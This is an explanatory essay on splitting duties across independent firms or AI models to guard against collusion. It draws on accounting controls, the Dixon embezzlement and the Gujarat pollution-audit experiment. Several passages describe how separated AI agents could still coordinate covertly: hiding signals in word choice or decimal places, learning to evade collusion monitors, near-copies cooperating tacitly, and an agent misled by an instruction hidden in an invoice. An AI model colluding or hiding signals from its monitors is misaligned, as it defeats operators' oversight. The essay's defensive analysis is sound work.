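# Splitting duties across independent organizations as a safeguard against emergent coordination

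## What is split, and what independence means

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person, firm or system can complete it, or complete and conceal it, alone. Accountants have relied on the idea for centuries. The textbook example is a cheque that needs two signatures. A well-run finance department also gives four jobs to different people: authorising a payment, holding the money, recording the transaction, and reconciling the record against the bank's. Separating the person who holds the cash from the person who keeps the books means that neither can steal and hide the theft without the other's help.

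The idea has a newer application in artificial intelligence. When a single AI system senses a situation, analyses it and decides what to do, nothing outside the system checks the result. One proposed safeguard gives these functions to separate firms, or to AI models built independently by different teams, so that covert coordination would need several parties to take part. How much protection this gives depends on what is separated and what the parties still share.

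A dam operator, for example, must decide when to open the spillway gates. Firm A owns the river gauges and supplies the sensor data. Firm B's model uses the data to forecast the water level. Firm C's model uses the forecast to recommend opening the gates or, in a more automated version, to open them itself. Opening the gates unnecessarily will flood the farms downstream, but the dam may fail if they stay shut during a real flood.

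### Coordination and collusion

Suppose that over some months the three firms' systems settle into a pattern in which the gates always open late, though nobody at any of the firms planned it. This is emergent coordination: joint behaviour among separate systems that nobody designed or ordered, with or without messages between them. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gives the idea a narrower form that researchers can measure. One of his tests takes a signal V that describes the whole group (at the dam, perhaps the delay before the gates open) and computes

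S = I(V now; V later) − the sum over members k of I(X_k now; V later),

where X_k is the behaviour of member k, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the members' separate contributions add up to. Riedl notes that redundancy among the members lowers the score, and can push it below zero even where real joint structure exists. The test therefore suits systems that fall into complementary roles. It can overlook systems that go wrong together by all doing the same thing, which is at least as worrying for the operator of a dam.

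Emergent coordination may be harmless or even useful. Collusion is coordination against the interests of those the parties should serve, here the operator and the people downstream. It is explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, describe tacit collusion as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate without an explicit agreement and so raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires communication, open or implicit, and treats agents that act together without it as coordinating or cooperating. The economists' broader usage is more helpful for a safeguard that works by keeping parties apart, because the operator loses the same protection whether or not B and C communicated.

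Intent is also a poor test. Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), observe that it may be hard to say a simple trading program intends to collude, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate in ways entirely unlike human communication.

### Three kinds of independence

Organizational independence means separate ownership, pay, management and legal liability. Technical independence means separate design, training data, base model, code and infrastructure. (A base model is the large general-purpose model that a developer adapts to a particular job; models that share a developer or a base model belong to one model family.) Informational independence means separate evidence, and no way to see or signal to the other party except through approved channels. A system can easily have some of these and lack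 the rest. If B and C both forecast the water level at the dam, their arrangement might look like any of the following:

| Arrangement | Organizational | Technical | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies that adapted the same base model, each with its own gauges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two divisions of one company, with unrelated models and separate gauges | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rival companies with unrelated models, both reading A's gauges | Yes | Yes | No |

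Software engineers have long drawn similar distinctions in independent verification and validation, in which an outside team checks that a program meets its specification and does what its users need. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts and describes four common arrangements. In the classical arrangement, the checking team has all three kinds of independence because it sits outside the developer's organization and reports to a part of the customer's organization that has no direct role in development. In the modified arrangement, a separate company does the checking, but the same office directs and funds both the checkers and the developers. An internal team works for the developer under different managers. An embedded team works beside the developers under the same managers,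 with the same checklists, and is barely independent. Internal checkers already know the system and cost less, and embedded ones give faster feedback, but both face peer pressure from the colleagues whose work they examine.

The National Academies also wanted checkers to have their own test tools. If they must share a compiler or simulator with the developer, they should test that tool separately, so that a flaw in it does not hide errors in the program.

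Hiring a separate company to check a developer's work does little to show that the check is independent. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* deals with projects in which the developer may choose the outside checker. The checker then has a contract with the developer and none with NASA, which makes it harder for NASA to learn what the checker has found. NASA therefore uses another team to monitor whether the checking takes place and whether the findings reach the people who need them. Under the standard NASA applies to these projects, technical independence means that the people who check took no part in development. That rule is sensible for human reviewers but too weak for AI models, because two models whose developers have never met may still have learned from much the same text.

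### Steps in a chain and checks that overlap

The three firms at the dam form a division in series, in which each party does a different step and passes its output on. This limits what one party can do alone. A can falsify a reading but does not control the gates. C can open the gates against B's forecast, but the records will show a mismatch. To both invent the evidence and act on it without leaving a trace, either firm would need a partner.

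There may be no one in the chain who checks the first step. C's model gets no data directly from the river. If a gauge sticks at two metres while the water climbs to five, B's model forecasts a calm night and C's model keeps the gates shut, even though B and C have both done their own steps correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, call this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input and the consequences often grow as the error moves along. They recommend checks on format and range at each handover. These would stop a reading of minus forty metres but not one of two metres, which is an ordinary depth for a river. They also recommend comparing the final output with the original task. This comes closer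 to catching the error, but whoever makes the comparison still needs a way to find out the river's actual level.

In an overlapping check, two or more parties examine the same question using evidence that each obtains separately. If the operator hires a fourth firm, D, to estimate the water level from satellite images, a stuck gauge will produce a disagreement between A and D, and the operator can send someone to look. This requires a second set of instruments and a rule for what to do with the gates while the disagreement lasts.

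A second model reading the same gauges is not an overlapping check in this sense. It may catch an error in B's arithmetic, but it inherits A's errors, and if it closely resembles B's model, it may miss B's errors too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out that shared failure can look just like genuine agreement, because every model gives the same confident answer and the system seems to the operator to be working.

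Overlapping checkers also have an advantage in informational independence. In a chain, C must see B's forecast to do its job, whereas two checkers of the same question need no contact until both have reported. Reid and colleagues suggest this for groups of AI agents, with each agent's first answer hidden from the others.

### Two calculations

How much a split helps depends on how many parties must turn bad to cause harm. Suppose each firm has a 0.05 chance of turning bad over some fixed period, independently of the others. If one firm ran the whole dam, the risk of harm would be 0.05. If harm requires all three firms to turn bad, the risk is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1/400 of the single-firm risk. If any one of the three can cause harm alone, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143, nearly three times the single-firm risk.

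Both figures can hold for the same dam. Suppose the gates open only if each firm approves electronically, based on its own evidence. A malicious opening then needs all three firms, so the split protects the farms. But any one firm can keep the gates shut in a flood by refusing, so the split makes that failure more likely. In the plain chain, with no separate approvals, one firm may be enough to cause either harm. A can fake or hide a flood, B can do the same with its forecast, and C can ignore the forecast if its model controls the gates.

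The low figure also depends on a non-collusion assumption, a stated condition that a design is safe only if named parties do not pool what they hold, in this case approvals.

Honest mistakes call for a different calculation. Suppose three checkers look for the same fault, and each has a 0.1 chance of missing it. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as fog that blinds every camera at once. The common cause has a 0.02 chance of occurring, and each checker has a 0.08 chance of missing the fault for its own reasons. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205, roughly twenty times the chance for independent checkers.

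| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if a fifth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 |

A fourth checker barely reduces the risk, and no number of checkers brings it below 0.02. Halving the share of misses that the checkers have in common, from a fifth to a tenth, would cut the risk with three checkers to about 0.011. An operator with money for a fourth checker would do better to spend it on making the existing three less alike.

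Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of failures that have a common cause, here 0.2. If each of n checkers (n ≥ 2) misses with chance q, the chance that all of them miss is roughly βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. Correlated error is the tendency of two systems to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, and beta is about the simplest way to measure it.

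The model gives every checker the same miss rate and treats q and β as constants, though an unusual flood might well raise both. It adds the two terms as if the events they represent could never occur together, which makes little difference at these sizes. More seriously, it assumes that the common cause always affects every checker. In its guidance on failures at nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends fuller models with a separate probability for each number of components that fail together. It tells analysts who count only the largest joint failures to check that the approximation is reasonable.

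The error can make the risk of missing a fault look too high or too low. Suppose that half of each checker's shared misses are common to all three checkers and the other half are shared with only one other checker. The chance that all three miss a fault then falls from 0.0205 to about 0.012. But if the operator goes by majority vote, so that two misses are enough to miss the fault, the chance of missing it rises from about 0.038 to about 0.043.

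Cascades also need separate treatment. The IAEA does not count them as common-cause failures, so the formula does not cover a stuck gauge that misleads first B and then C.

The same arithmetic applies to bad faith. If a fifth of each firm's chance of turning bad comes from something that turns all three, such as an investor with a controlling stake in each, the chance of a malicious opening is 0.01 + 0.04³, or about 0.01, which is eighty times the 0.000125 that the operator might have expected. The fifth is only an illustration. How often separately built AI models err together has to be measured.

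### How separated parties can still act together

Beta can rise above zero only if something links the parties. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions cannot become correlated without some transfer of information, which can come from a common cause as well as from a message. At the dam, the link could be messages, shared incentives, shared training, a common dependency, or one party dominating the rest.

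Messages are the most familiar route, and the easiest to detect when the parties talk openly, because a log of the traffic between B and C would show the plan. The parties may also hide a signal inside ordinary traffic (steganography), in their choice of words or in the size or timing of a number. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed data forms instead of free text, because agents that cannot write freely have fewer channels for open collusion. A form can still carry a signal, for example in the last decimal place of a forecast. Reid and colleagues also caution developers against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, since that rewards agents for finding less visible ways to collude.

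Shared incentives can coordinate firms without any communication. Suppose the operator cuts every firm's fee after a false alarm but not after a late opening. A rounds its readings down, B lowers its forecast slightly and C waits a little longer. Each firm acts for its own reasons, but together the adjustments make a late opening more likely. Separate ownership does not prevent this if the owners have all signed the same contract. If the firms can also watch one another over time, they may be able to enforce the pattern. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list the conditions under which collusion tends to last: a small group that interacts repeatedly, large mutual gains, high barriers to newcomers, a way to detect and punish defectors, and weak outside monitoring. Three firms on a long contract meet the first condition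 from the start.

Shared training can give two models the same blind spots, so that both miss the same flood. It might also support a kind of cooperation that Hammond and colleagues describe. An agent that faces a near copy of itself may reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, it can expect the copy to cooperate too. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. If B's and C's models came from one model family and reasoned this way, each could expect the other to stay silent about a fault without asking it to. This possibility is more speculative than the shared blind spot, which doesn't require either model to reason about the other.

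A common dependency is a supplier, dataset, model, tool or assumption that supposedly independent parties share. Shared training is one example, but others have nothing to do with AI. The IAEA uses the term "coupling factor" for whatever exposes a group of components to the same cause of failure, such as similar design, location, environment or maintenance procedures. It generally treats fully diverse components as immune to such shared failures, but warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Two unrelated forecasting models have the same weakness if they run in the same data centre or use the same survey of the riverbed, and the operator may not know it. Reid and colleagues expect firms that deal with one another to use the same few commercial AI providers, and a firm cannot see which model its counterpart uses unless an agreement requires disclosure.

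Finally, one party may dominate the rest. If B's forecasts are far better than anything C could produce, C's model may come to approve whatever B sends. Reid and colleagues list unequal information and capability among their risk factors. The information gap can widen over repeated dealings, and the stronger agent is better placed to find and exploit a flaw in the weaker one. Language models also tend to move towards what other agents appear to agree on, even when it is wrong. B's dominance may instead be commercial. If B is C's largest customer, C has a reason to keep quiet, however well its engineers designed its model. Once B can get both A and C to go along with it, a malicious opening takes one bad firm instead of three, and the risk goes back up from 0.000125 to 0.05.

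## Separation of duties in company accounts

The four duties that a finance department keeps apart form six pairs, and each pair would allow a different fraud. In the table below, one dishonest employee holds both duties in a pair, while honest colleagues do the other two and don't look beyond their own tasks.

| Duties combined | What the employee can do |
|---|---|
| Authorising payments and holding the money | Approve a payment to a supplier that does not exist and keep the money |
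| Authorising and recording | Approve payments to her own firm and enter them as routine repairs |
| Authorising and reconciling | Approve a false payment, then pass it as genuine when the bank statement arrives |
| Holding and recording | Pocket a customer's payment and write off the customer's debt |
| Holding and reconciling | Take money from the account and report that the books and the bank agree |
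| Recording and reconciling | Change a supplier's bank details to her own, then tick off the payment on the statement |

The last pair is probably the least useful to a thief, who must wait for a genuine invoice and hope the unpaid supplier is slow to complain. In *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concentrates on separating authority, custody and accounting. If managers have too few staff to separate these functions, it tells them to design another control.

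Banks use a smaller version called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another must confirm it before it goes through. A checker who sees only what the maker typed is more likely to catch a misplaced zero than a plausible invoice for work that nobody did.

### From ledgers to computers

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight principles for protecting information in computers. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people or programs, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must give the correct command before a nuclear weapon fires. Another of their principles was to minimise what users share,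 since anything shared may carry information from one user to another. Storing both keys on the same server would break this principle, even though the lock would still need two keys.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney developed the bookkeepers' rule into a fuller model, in a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989). Military computer security dealt mainly with who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses cared more about preventing false entries, and that this required different mechanisms.

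In their model, users can change important data, such as account balances, only by running certified procedures. A procedure for paying a supplier, for instance, must reduce the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by the same amount. A separate verification procedure confirms that all the data is valid at some starting point. If every certified procedure keeps valid data valid, then by induction the data will still be valid after any number of transactions.

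That argument shows only that the books are internally consistent. Clark and Wilson gave the example of an employee who orders goods from a fictitious company, records their arrival, records the invoice and authorises the payment. The books balance even though no goods arrived. A computer usually can't check the warehouse, so the model relies on different people doing the four steps. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and somebody must certify that the list keeps incompatible duties apart.

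The model also bars anyone who can certify a procedure from running it. Otherwise, a programmer could write a payment procedure that sends a little of each payment to her own account, certify it and then use it. The rule requires at least two people to take part before a new procedure runs on real data.

In their comments on the 1987 workshop, Clark and Wilson acknowledged that their model works best when records can be compared with an external reality. At the dam, it would suit firm A's gauge readings, which an inspector can test with a measuring pole, better than firm B's weather forecasts, which nobody can check until the day comes.

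### Static and dynamic separation

A company can apply the rule to people's jobs or to individual transactions. Static separation bars anyone who holds one role from ever holding a conflicting one. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same transaction.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) illustrates the difference with a purchasing department. A clerk enters each invoice, a purchasing officer verifies that the goods came at the agreed price, and a supervisor authorises payment. Static separation would confine each person to one step. In a real office, an idle officer will help the clerks enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify an unusually complicated one. Nash and Poland consider this safe as long as the officer never verifies an invoice she entered and the supervisor never authorises payment on one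 he verified.

They proposed a simple way to enforce this. Each invoice carries a label with a space for every type of step, where the system records the name of whoever completes it. Before someone takes the next step, the system checks that they are allowed to do that type of work and that their name is not already on the label.

Dynamic separation makes better use of a small staff. It may also make one form of collusion easier, because two officers who can each enter and verify invoices can approve each other's false ones and profit equally. Clark and Wilson preferred to divide work among people whose conflicting motives would discourage collusion. They expected people, not computers, to judge whose motives conflict.

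### The theft in Dixon, Illinois

Rita Crundwell became comptroller and treasurer of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1983. The U.S. Attorney's Office put her thefts between December 1990 and her arrest in April 2012 at $53,740,394 (*Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*). She could move money between the city's accounts and write cheques on them, so she both authorised payments and controlled the money. She also produced the paperwork that justified the payments and collected the city's post, including the bank statements needed to reconcile the accounts. Shaw Local (2013), a local news site, reported that she alone oversaw the city's money.

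The scheme depended on a bank account that she opened in the city's name on 18 December 1990. She called it the Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account, and no other official knew about it. On 8 September 2009, for example, she wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid them into a third, the city's real Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque from the fund to "Treasurer" and deposited it in the secret account. A false invoice, purportedly from the State of Illinois, listed the payment as the cost of a sewer project. She then moved $225,000 to her horse-breeding business to cover a cheque for a horse.

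Prosecutors counted 159 false invoices. When Crundwell was away, she asked a relative or a colleague to set her mail aside, including the statements for the secret account. At budget meetings she blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and late payments from the state. Her thefts grew from about $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008.

Dixon did have outside auditors. Clifton Gunderson, which later became part of CliftonLarsonAllen, had audited the city since 1988, according to Star Tribune's *Minneapolis accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen will pay Illinois city $35M* (2013). A smaller firm, Janis Card and Associates, took over the audits in 2005. The city paid its auditors, which can give them a reason to be lenient, but the known failures were more basic.

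Two people who worked on Dixon's account for Clifton said in depositions that the firm did not verify the projects on the false invoices, Shaw Local reported in *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013). The firm also missed visible signs of forgery, such as the lack of the state emblem. The city's lawyer alleged in court papers that when the auditors asked about all the city's accounts, Fifth Third Bank left out the secret account it held.

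As well as auditing Dixon, Clifton did the city's bookkeeping every month and its payroll a couple of times a month, the city's finance director told reporters (CPA Practice Advisor, 2013). Moving to a new auditor, Samuel Card, in 2005 might have separated bookkeeping from auditing, but Illinois's professional regulator found that Card had relied inappropriately on the city and on Clifton's financial work, according to findings reproduced in Kraft and Allen's *Dixon, IL Record Breaking Embezzlement still making waves* (2015). The regulator refused to renew Card's licence for at least ten years. It also fined Clifton's successor firm $40,000 for failing to design audits in 2002–2005 that would have detected significant fraud.

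The two accounting firms and the bank paid Dixon $40 million in a settlement, without admitting liability. CliftonLarsonAllen paid $35.15 million of that, and its chief executive described the failure to detect the fraud as a "shared responsibility".

A city employee discovered the theft in the autumn of 2011 while standing in for Crundwell, who was on a long unpaid holiday. The employee requested all of Dixon's bank statements, found the secret account and showed the records to the mayor. The mayor had never heard of the account and went to law enforcement.

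The stand-in had much less organizational independence than the auditors, since she worked for the city and was doing Crundwell's job. She succeeded because she saw evidence that Crundwell had not selected. The auditors treated the invoices Crundwell gave them as proof. An auditor who had got a complete list of accounts from the bank, or asked the state whether it had built the sewers, would have had a good chance of ending the fraud years earlier.

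### When the separated employees collude

If someone else in Dixon had received the bank statements, Crundwell would have needed that person's help or silence. Separation of duties can make a thief need an accomplice, but it cannot guarantee that the thief won't find one. GAO accepts that managers cannot absolutely prevent colleagues from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together. Clark and Wilson likewise described the method as effective except against collusion, and noted that auditors routinely certify systems on the assumption that there has been none. The dam's three approvals rely on the same kind of assumption.

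Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for some tasks, so that accomplices could not count on working together. Nash and Poland described a commercial product with a similar purpose, a hand-held device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between financial institutions. It split as many as twelve authorising officers into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team, and every payment needed an approval from both teams. If the managers picked one of six officers from each team at random, a corrupt pair with one member on each team would be activated together on one day in 36, on average. That would usually prevent a fraud that had to happen on a certain day, but a pair with no deadline could wait until they were both activated.

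The largest body of evidence on workplace collusion comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
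|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

The median loss with three or more perpetrators is almost six times the loss with one. ACFE suggests that this is partly because groups can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but the figures don't rule out other explanations. Large frauds may need more people, or those who commit them may work in places where there is more to steal. The ranges also overlap a good deal, with a quarter of lone perpetrators taking $250,000 or more.

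Many of the accomplices did not work for the victim. Of all accomplices, 48% were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. The median loss was $200,000 when the accomplices included other employees, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers. Dividing duties inside a company offers little protection against some of these schemes. If a purchasing officer and a supplier agree on an inflated price and share the difference, the goods still arrive, the entries are correct and the bank statement matches the books. The honest employees in the other three roles cannot detect the fraud unless one of them knows the market price.

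The 49% covers only frauds that somebody detected and investigated, so it does not measure how often separation of duties fails. ACFE acknowledges that its data does not represent all workplace fraud. Groups may be over-represented, because each extra participant might talk, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey. They may also be under-represented, if groups are better at hiding what they do. A typical case in the survey lasted 12 months before detection, while Crundwell's lasted more than 21 years. If she had retired in 2010 and closed the account, her fraud might never have appeared in any statistics.

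The survey is even less able to show what separation prevented. If an employee decides not to steal because she would need a partner, there is no case to investigate. Suppose 1,000 companies without separation suffer 40 frauds by individuals and 10 by groups, so groups commit a fifth of the total. The companies then separate duties, which stops 35 of the individual frauds and none of the group frauds. Groups now commit 10 of the remaining 15 frauds, or two-thirds, even though the total has fallen by 70%. A high share of collusion could therefore mean that the rule is working well against lone thieves. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without separated duties, including those that had no fraud.

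### What separation costs, and one agent in several roles

Separating duties slows each transaction, which has to wait for another person, and adds the expense of paying that person. Small organizations find this hardest. In ACFE's survey, organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, $126,000, though the survey does not show how much of this was due to combined duties.

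The rule is also hard to follow when the second person is absent. Nash and Poland gave the example of a lunch break, when the only employee present who is authorised to do a task may have already worked on the item. They warned that if the system makes everyone wait, staff will break the rule, for instance by "borrowing" a colleague's password. Their solution was to let another qualified employee redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it, much like crossing out one signature on a document and adding another. This keeps the work moving and leaves an accurate record, but it protects the company only if the employee who redoes the step examines the invoice before signing it.

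Because an AI purchasing agent can work without breaks, a company may be tempted to let it do the whole job. Suppose the agent has three accounts, one for entering invoices, one for verifying deliveries and one for approving payments. The log will show three users, and a system that enforces static separation between accounts will detect no violation. Clark and Wilson described the same problem with human users. They wrote that a computer cannot tell whether two registered users are really the same person, so they proposed requiring two people to add a user. They also wanted companies to state separation rules in terms of people rather than accounts, since it is people who commit fraud.

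If one agent operates all three accounts, a dishonest supplier has to deceive only that agent, perhaps with an instruction hidden in the text of an invoice. An honest error can also pass through every step. If the agent reads $1,500 as $15,000 when it enters the invoice and then checks the amount against its own notes, the check won't catch the error. And if the agent can write and install its own payment scripts, it both certifies procedures and runs them, which Clark and Wilson's model forbids.

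The company could keep a person in charge of final approval. But if the agent also prepares the file that the approver reads, the approver is in much the same position as Dixon's auditors were with Crundwell's invoices. The approver needs to get the bank statement directly from the bank, and the delivery record from someone who has counted the boxes.

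## Paid auditors in Gujarat and the theory of divided supervisors

In a finance department, one employer hires both the clerk and the person who checks the clerk, but when the checker is a separate firm, the party being checked often hires it. The city of Dixon paid its own auditors, though the case doesn't establish whether the fees made them lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of such payments in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private firms audit factories' pollution. The audit firms had their own owners and staff, but the factories chose and paid them.

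Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. Each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. The regulator also acted against factories when it had evidence, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities at least once to about 10% of the factories in the sample.

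Nobody involved trusted the audits. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. An auditor who did all the work at the going price would have lost money, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

### The experiment

The sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have a private audit. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

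Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random from the firms that had volunteered. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges held a different class of licence and could never audit these factories, so they had no future business to protect.

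The fourth change, accuracy pay, came only in the second year. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This left the average fee at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of factories under the old rules. The auditors of those factories had no warning, and their pay did not depend on the results. The researchers could therefore compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

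### Readings just below the limit

The clearest example is particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
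|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

A cluster of readings below a limit can occur without fraud. Factories might buy just enough filtering to comply, or officials might have set the limit where most factories could meet it. In either case, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster, but they didn't. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which fits with auditors inventing readings, since an auditor who hasn't measured anything has no reason to report an unusually good figure when an ordinary pass will do.

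Under the old rules, 56% of backcheck readings across all pollutants were within the limit, while the share auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones. Much of that difference came from several extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had records of violations. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution.

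The share of compliant readings rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because truthful reports changed a factory's behaviour only when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against readings up to one and a half times the limit.

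### What the design can isolate

Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the new rules as a whole with the improvement. The design can also rule out the possibility that better auditors had joined the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules, where someone other than the factory hired the auditors and might check their work.

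The experiment cannot show how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of it. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at these factories had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But no randomly chosen group went without the bonus in the second year, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The evidence that backchecks had a separate effect is even weaker.

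Duflo and colleagues think that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the factory. Backchecks would do less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment at the old price would not pay auditors enough to take the samples. A government that copied only the central fund would have little reason to expect the 80% fall.

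The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the study, credits the study with improving Gujarat's audit system.

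J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that Duflo co-founded, considers it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions of the reforms in other audit markets. The paper itself is more cautious, and notes that the findings may not carry over to other sectors or countries. That caution seems right for AI, where testers may lack a standard as definite as a legal limit on dust.

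### The price of an honest report

Economists had a theory of bribed supervisors well before the experiment. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal the next year, modelled a three-level organization in which a principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In Gujarat these would be the regulator, the factory and the auditor. Tirole's theme was that coalitions, here between supervisor and agent, can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

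A simplified version shows what the principal has to pay. Suppose the supervisor has evidence against the agent, which he can hide but cannot forge. Let G be the agent's gain if the evidence stays hidden, so G is also the largest bribe the agent will pay. The supervisor may value a bribe at less than its face value, because he has to disguise it, so let each rupee be worth k to him, where k is between 0 and 1. The principal can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor a reward w for revealing the evidence, provided that

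w ≥ kG.

If an honest report would cost a factory 100 rupees and each rupee of a bribe is worth 0.8 rupees to the auditor, the reward must be at least 80 rupees. The principal can reduce the required reward by making bribes harder to pay, which lowers k, or by making the penalty milder, which lowers G but gives the factory less reason to clean up.

The Gujarat reform fits into the same condition with two additions. Let V be the future business that an auditor loses by reporting honestly, and let d be the chance that a backcheck exposes a false report, which then costs the auditor F. Honesty pays when

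w + dF ≥ kG + V.

Under the old rules, w was zero, d was close to zero and V was large, so an auditor had reason to lie even if no factory offered a bribe. Random assignment and central payment removed most of V. Backchecks raised d, and the bonus raised w. The bonus was probably too small to have much effect alone. An auditor that dropped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, and a factory that expected to lose its electricity might well have paid a larger bribe than that.

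The assumption that a supervisor cannot forge evidence matters because a reward for reporting violations would otherwise give him a reason to invent them, or to threaten to. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by paying auditors for agreement with the backchecks, so that readings were penalised for being too high as well as too low.

Tirole's model also assumes that the supervisor has already done some monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended it to an earlier deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. In Gujarat monitoring was expensive, and audits that sold for less than the cost of the samples look much like such deals.

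### Dividing the evidence between two inspectors

Raising the reward is one way to satisfy Tirole's condition. Another is to divide the monitoring among several regulators, none of whom the principal can trust. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that this division can make collusion cheaper to prevent.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how. A factory might break the rules on water, air, or both. It is fined 20 if one violation is reported and shut down, which costs it 100, if both are. An inspection has a 50% chance of producing evidence of a water violation and, independently, a 50% chance of producing evidence of an air violation. Inspectors can hide evidence but cannot forge it, the factory knows what they have found, and a bribe is worth its full value to the inspector (k = 1). Inspectors stay honest if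 the reward is at least as large as the bribe.

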